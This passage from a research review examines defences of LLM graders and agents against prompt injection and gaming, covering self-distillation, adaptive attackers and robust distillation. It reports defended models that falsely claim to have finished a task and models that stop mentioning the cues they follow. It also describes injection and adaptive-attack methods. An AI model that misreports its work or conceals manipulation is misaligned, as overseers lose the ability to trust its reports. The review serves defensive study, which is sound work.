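Qwen's results leave it unclear whether a strong model needs this training. The researchers also tried putting markers around tool outputs and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success against Qwen to the same 0.9%, and Qwen completed slightly more clean tasks (89.7%) than after self-distillation. But attack success against Gemma was higher with the markers (43.9%) than without them. Like protective instructions for graders, this defence requires no training but can work on one model and fail on another.

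Some other results are weaker too. Nemotron's success rate on ToolTalk, a test of ordinary conversations with tools, fell from 46.2% to 42.7%. At the layer where injections changed the trained Gemma's activations most, they still had about half their original effect. In a separate check on 72 attacked cases, the model began the attacker's tool call 12.5% of the time, down from 62.5%.

All three models are larger than the small graders that a school might want to run. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to models with 3 and 7 billion weights that process images, audio and video. Their frozen copy receives the same input with the injected part blanked out. Attack success fell to zero or nearly zero for every kind of media, which suggests that the method doesn't need a large model.

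### Defended models that ignore too much

A defence can also teach a model to ignore legitimate content. In one example, a user asks the agent to change a password, and a tool emails a verification code. The original Gemma reads the code and changes the password. After supervised fine-tuning on injected examples, the model doesn't read the code but still claims to have finished.

*RAISED* describes eleven such tasks for Gemma and Nemotron. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none of them, those trained with SecAlign++, an existing defence based on preference training, completed five, and those trained with RAISED completed all eleven. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is. They argue that defensive training repeatedly penalises acting on instructions in tool outputs and rarely rewards it, so the model learns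 to avoid such instructions altogether.

The equivalent in grading would be lost partial credit. A grader that had learned to disregard instructions might give no marks for a configuration command that a networking question asked for. To keep agents from ignoring legitimate guidance, the researchers generated tasks that the model could complete only by following such guidance from a tool. Without those tasks, the share of clean tasks completed fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. A grader's training data should likewise include many honest answers that resemble injections.

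An attack can also distort a response without making the model obey. Hong and colleagues tested ARGUS, an existing defence, on questions about audio recordings that contained spoken commands. Their 3-billion-parameter model answered 60.6% of questions correctly on clean recordings and 25.9% on attacked ones. With ARGUS, the model almost never obeyed the commands, but it answered only 33.1% of questions correctly under attack. With self-distillation, it answered 60.1% correctly under attack. A grader could fail in the same way as the ARGUS model if it ignored an injected request for a 9 but gave a 2 instead of a 4.

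To detect such effects, Hong and colleagues measure the divergence between a model's predictions with and without the injected part. The divergence was 6.26 for the undefended model, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 after self-distillation. The same measure would be useful for graders. An injection might raise the probability of a 9 from 2% to 30% while the most likely score remains a 4, in which case the score shift would be zero even though the grader was close to failing.

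Irpan and colleagues also saw a loss of usefulness when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to repeat the refusals it gave to plain prompts. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Their training examples were all refusals, with nothing like RAISED's clean half to preserve ordinary behaviour. They expect that adding harmless examples would largely solve the problem.

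A model trained to ignore an injection may also stop mentioning it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. After training on whole responses to the prompt without the cue, models that still followed the cue admitted it less often. If a grader stopped mentioning injections, the school would get no warning from its comments that an examinee had tried to manipulate it. The paper's alternative, which matches only how often the model chooses the cued answer, largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue. In a grader, that would mean matching the scores without constraining the comments.

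### Attackers who adapt

The RAISED tests used fixed attacks, which nobody adjusted to the model under attack. Defences that do well against fixed attacks often do much worse against attackers who can adapt to them. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this is partly because hand-written attacks cover too few possibilities, so a model trained on them may fail on unseen attacks even in the same scenario.

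SecOPD tested the SecAlign++ recipe, under the name Meta-SecAlign, on Qwen3.6-27B. Six fixed attacks succeeded against it in 28.9% of cases, compared with 99.4% for the undefended model. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defence and allowed it ten attempts per case. These attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model (97.9%).

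On Gemma, SecAlign++ and RAISED had looked equally robust to fixed attacks on AgentDojo, which succeeded 1.1% and 1.0% of the time. RAISED's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would withstand an attacker who adapts. The RAISED paper tried the same attack program, but for most models the attacker never received any reward and so couldn't learn. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence of robustness. SecOPD's own model is more hopeful, because the trained attacker succeeded against it only 9.0% of the time. SecOPD's training resembles RAISED's, except that the model learns from its own responses under attack.

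How much this matters for a grader depends on the exam. In the Taiwanese course, examinees could run the grader often enough to refine an attack by hand. They couldn't do that in an exam with a single submission, but anyone who obtained a copy of the grader could search for a successful wording in advance and share it.

Changing the training attacks as the model improves may help. Akhondzadeh and colleagues begin each training round with new attacks on the latest version of the model, and use a separate loss term to keep its responses to ordinary prompts close to what they were. Attacks succeeded less often than against earlier defences, but the model still refused too many harmless requests. If a grader were trained this way, measuring the MAE on honest answers after each round would show whether it was becoming too strict.

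## Why a robust teacher can produce a fragile student model

A small model can be easier to fool when it learns from a more robust teacher. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classifiers, where an attack has an exact definition. In most of the experiments below, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy under attack is the share of images a model still classifies correctly after the most damaging change a search can find.

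### An early defence that hid the problem

Hinton and colleagues used distillation to make models smaller. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used it to defend against adversarial attacks. They trained one network, then trained a second network of the same design on the first network's output probabilities. They reported that the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

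Carlini and Wagner broke this method, defensive distillation, with three types of attack. Goldblum and colleagues attribute its apparent success to *gradient masking*, in which the gradients an attacker follows become useless but the model stays just as easy to fool. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also classes defensive distillation as a possible case of gradient masking.

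Suppose a network trained at a softmax temperature of 30 gives one of two classes a probability of 0.95 at that temperature. Its logits must differ by about 88, because $30 \ln 19 \approx 88$. At temperature 1, the other class then has a probability of about $10^{-38}$, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. The gradient of this probability is therefore almost zero and gives an attacker little to follow, but an attacker who works from the logits can still find a useful direction in which to change the image.

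When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a teacher that had not been adversarially trained, using temperature 30, the student models correctly classified over 93% of clean images but none of the attacked ones. A failed search for adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the search had a fair chance of finding one.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially robust distillation, the method of Goldblum and colleagues, worked where plain distillation had failed. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it raised the small network's accuracy under attack from 1.30% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%. The same network reached 22.80% when trained adversarially without a teacher.

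A teacher that had not been hardened could also produce a robust student with this method, though sometimes a less robust one. Accuracy on both clean and attacked images fell when the target came from the teacher's output on the attacked image instead of the clean one, as it does in Maloyan's version of adversarial distillation.

Another result hints at why some robust teachers produce fragile students. Goldblum and colleagues found that, in plain distillation, putting more weight on the true labels made the small network more accurate on clean images but much easier to fool. Its accuracy under attack was 38.21% with no weight on the true labels, 28.36% with a weight of 1%, and 9.65% with 5%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 76.86% to 91.58%.

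A very confident teacher supplies nearly the same information as a plain label. This may explain why one student model reached only 5.46% accuracy under attack after learning from a large robust teacher. The student classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, compared with its teacher's 84.41%, as one would expect if it had learned mostly from labels.

The gradient matching proposed in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* works differently. Input gradients describe how the output changes when the input changes slightly. If the models agree on an image $x$ and their gradients there also agree, they should nearly agree on a slightly altered image, because

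$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta$$

for a small change $\delta$. In the paper's experiments, robustness transferred better under this condition than with other methods, without a loss of clean accuracy, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and an added sentence isn't one. Matching gradients also requires access to the teacher's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

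### Robust overfitting

A student trained to match a robust teacher on attacked images may still not be robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) links the remaining failures to *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images during adversarial training but peaks and then falls on new images.

One study compared the best and final versions of ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, during ordinary adversarial training. The final version had lost 10.21% of the test images, meaning that it misclassified them under attack although the best version had classified them correctly, and had gained only 3.30%. Without an attack, it still classified over 95% of the lost images correctly, so a test on clean images would have missed most of the damage.

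A teacher can pass overfitting on to its student. Lee and Chung took two teachers from a single training run, one from the peak and one from the end, and distilled each into a new network of the same design. The peak version reduced overfitting in its student, while the final version made it worse. All the networks were the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

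Lee and Chung suspected that certain training images cause robust overfitting. To find them, they trained 60 copies of each network, using six methods with ten random starts each. Two methods were forms of adversarial training, and the other four were adversarially robust distillation from different teachers. They tested every copy at its peak. An image counts as *robustly unlearnable* for a network if all 60 copies misclassify it under attack, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

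| Network, from smallest to largest | Unlearnable, out of 50,000 | Learnable, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The largest network correctly classifies most of the images that the smallest one misclassifies, so the images alone can't explain the errors. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks lack the capacity to represent some of the features needed for robust classification.

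But capacity may not explain the entire drop. A large network can also classify a training image correctly by memorising it, and testing at the peak limits memorisation but doesn't rule it out. The number of learnable images also doesn't rise steadily with network size, and is lowest for the largest network.

For ResNet-18, the number of unlearnable images also grew with the strength of the attack, from 38 when the attacker could change pixel values by at most 2 to 5,217 at the usual limit of 8 and 7,865 at 10.

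### The gradient from a confident teacher

A short calculation shows why the teacher's confidence matters on these images. Take a problem with two classes. Let $z$ be the student model's margin on the attacked input and $t$ the teacher's margin on the clean input. A margin is positive when the model favours the correct class, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into that class's probability. Lee and Chung's distillation loss is

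$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sigma(t)\,\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(-t)\,\log(1+e^{z})$$

The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the derivative of $\log(1+e^{z})$ is $\sigma(z)$. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz} = -\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) + \big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\sigma(z) = \sigma(z) - \sigma(t)$$

The gradient is the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. Training moves $z$ against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the margin and a positive one lowers it.

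| Student's margin $z$ | Uncertain teacher, $t = 0$ | Confident teacher, $t = 4$ | True label, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.38 | −0.86 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

If the student gives each possible class for an image about the same probability, its margin is about 0. Training it to match an uncertain teacher then keeps the margin there, and shrinks the margin if the student becomes confident. Training it to match a confident teacher keeps moving it towards the correct class almost as strongly as training on the true label would.

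### How the student comes to memorise noise

That push is useful if the student can learn the feature that made the teacher confident. Lee and Chung analyse a case where it can't. In their setup, each example has several patches. One contains a feature that reveals the class, and the rest contain random noise. In most examples, both the teacher and the student can use the feature. A few examples contain a different feature, which the confident teacher can use but the student, a two-layer network, cannot detect.

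At first, training goes well with either teacher. The student learns the feature it can detect, its margins on most examples grow, and the gradients from those examples shrink towards zero. On the few other examples, its margin stays near 0, so the confident teacher's labels continue to produce updates towards a larger margin. The student can raise its margin on these examples only by using their noise, so each update strengthens its response to that noise. Because the size of an update depends on the square of the existing response, the response grows slowly at first and then increasingly fast. Eventually the student fits these examples by memorising their noise.

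An attacker can exploit those patterns by adding a faint version of a memorised one to a new example, which can outweigh the feature that the student learned properly. Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the student's error under attack approaches zero with an uncertain teacher over a long but limited training period. With a confident teacher, or with true labels alone, the error is at least about one half, no better than guessing between two classes. A few unlearnable examples are enough to cause this failure.

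The proof probably makes memorisation easier by assuming that the attacker can change only the patch with the feature during training, but the whole input during testing. If training attacks could also alter the noise, relying on it might hurt the student more. Lee and Chung regard the restriction as an idealisation and argue that failure even in this setting points to the teacher's supervision. Their image experiments are better evidence on this point because the training attacks could change any pixel.

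### Tests on real images

If a network only memorises the unlearnable images, their labels shouldn't matter. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images and trained it adversarially. Under attack, it still matched the shuffled labels with nearly 100% accuracy, and its accuracy on new images rose and fell as it had with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. These results are strong evidence that the network had learned little of general use from the unlearnable images.

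Another experiment used training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust overfitting worsened with ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, the student's accuracy on new images under attack stayed stable even at 20%. This student never reached 100% accuracy on its training images, as one would expect if it had not fitted the unlearnable ones.

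The next table compares four teachers, named after the researchers who developed them, each distilled into ResNet-18. Entropy measures a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images, from 0 when it is certain to about 2.3 when it considers all ten classes equally likely. The two accuracy columns appear to use different attacks, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy under attack | Teacher's entropy | Student's accuracy under attack |
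|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 56.94% | 1.906 | 55.47% |
| Rebuffi | 64.20% | 1.582 | 53.48% |
| Bartoldson | 73.71% | 0.872 | 44.39% |
| Gowal | 63.38% | 0.198 | 41.85% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student, and the students' ranking by robustness exactly matched their teachers' ranking by entropy. The best and worst students differed by about 14 points. When the attacker could change pixel values by only 2, which left almost no unlearnable images, the difference shrank to about 2 points. The theory predicts that a teacher's confidence should do little harm when the student can learn nearly all the images.

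### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

Lee and Chung propose choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on the unlearnable images. Training 60 models to find those images would take a lot of computation, so as a shortcut they adversarially train one small network and collect the training images that this network, at its peak, misclassifies under attack. They then measure each teacher's average entropy on attacked versions of those images.

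Across 19 public models, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's accuracy under attack, whereas the teacher's own robustness predicted that accuracy poorly.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung tried five methods with a confident teacher (entropy 0.059) and an uncertain one (1.882). The confident teacher's students averaged 40.68% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.59% for the uncertain teacher's, although the confident teacher was about 8 points more robust. On clean images, the two groups differed by less than 1 point (84.33% and 85.10%).

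The rule can't work on entropy alone, because a teacher that gave every class equal probability would have the highest entropy. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become through adversarial training alone, so the rule is used only to choose among teachers that are already robust. It is also unclear whether a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images in particular makes the student more robust. The Chen teachers were trained with low temperature distillation and may be less confident on all images. Comparing the rule with one based on entropy over all training images would help separate these explanations.

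### What changes for a grader

The gradient carries over easily to graders that assign a probability to each score. In distillation at temperature 1, the gradient for each score's logit is the student's probability for that score minus the teacher's. The rest of the theory depends on assumptions that fit grading less well.

The theory's attacks are small changes spread over an image, which weaken the feature that reveals the class without removing it. An examinee who adds a command to an answer leaves the original text intact and gives the grader something new to respond to. A student model that follows instructions could then give the attacked answer a 9 without having memorised any noise. The theory seems to fit gaming better, where examinees exploit accidental features of the training answers. For example, a large teacher might confidently give 8 to a correct but unusual explanation that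 the student model can't follow. If the student model learned to associate 8 with a phrase in that answer, anyone who copied the phrase might gain marks.

A scale of scores complicates the idea of uncertainty because scores have an order that entropy ignores. A teacher that gives 4 and 5 equal probability has the same entropy as one that gives 0 and 10 equal probability, although the first has narrowed the score to two adjacent values. Having more than two possible scores isn't a problem in itself, since the image experiments used ten classes. Lee and Chung's proof measures error only on examples with the feature that the student can learn, but a school has to mark the other answers too. A grader that had learned to be uncertain about those answers would still need to give them a score or pass them to a person.

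The third difference is the student model. Lee and Chung's proof concerns a two-layer network that starts from small random weights and can never detect one of the features. A pretrained LLM starts with extensive knowledge of language, so few answers may be unlearnable for it. It would also train for much less time. The image classifiers trained for 200 epochs, and in the self-distillation experiment their robustness typically peaked after 100 to 120. SteadyEval's filter trained for five. However, LLMs can memorise training examples, and attacks on a grader vary much more than small changes to pixels, which could make more answers unlearnable.

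How a developer collects the teacher's scores could matter as much as the choice of teacher. Response-based distillation uses only the written score, so the student trains as if the teacher were completely confident about every answer. Recording the teacher's probabilities, or sampling its score several times, would preserve some of the teacher's uncertainty.

The theory suggests that a small grader will be easier to fool if its teacher is confident about answers that the small grader cannot score reliably under attack. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. The refusal experiments with language models don't test it, because they didn't compare teachers by confidence on such inputs. If the hypothesis is right, longer training with a confident teacher should reduce the score shift on the training answers but increase it on new ones, while the MAE on clean answers stays about the same.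 With an equally accurate but less confident teacher, the shift on new answers should increase less.
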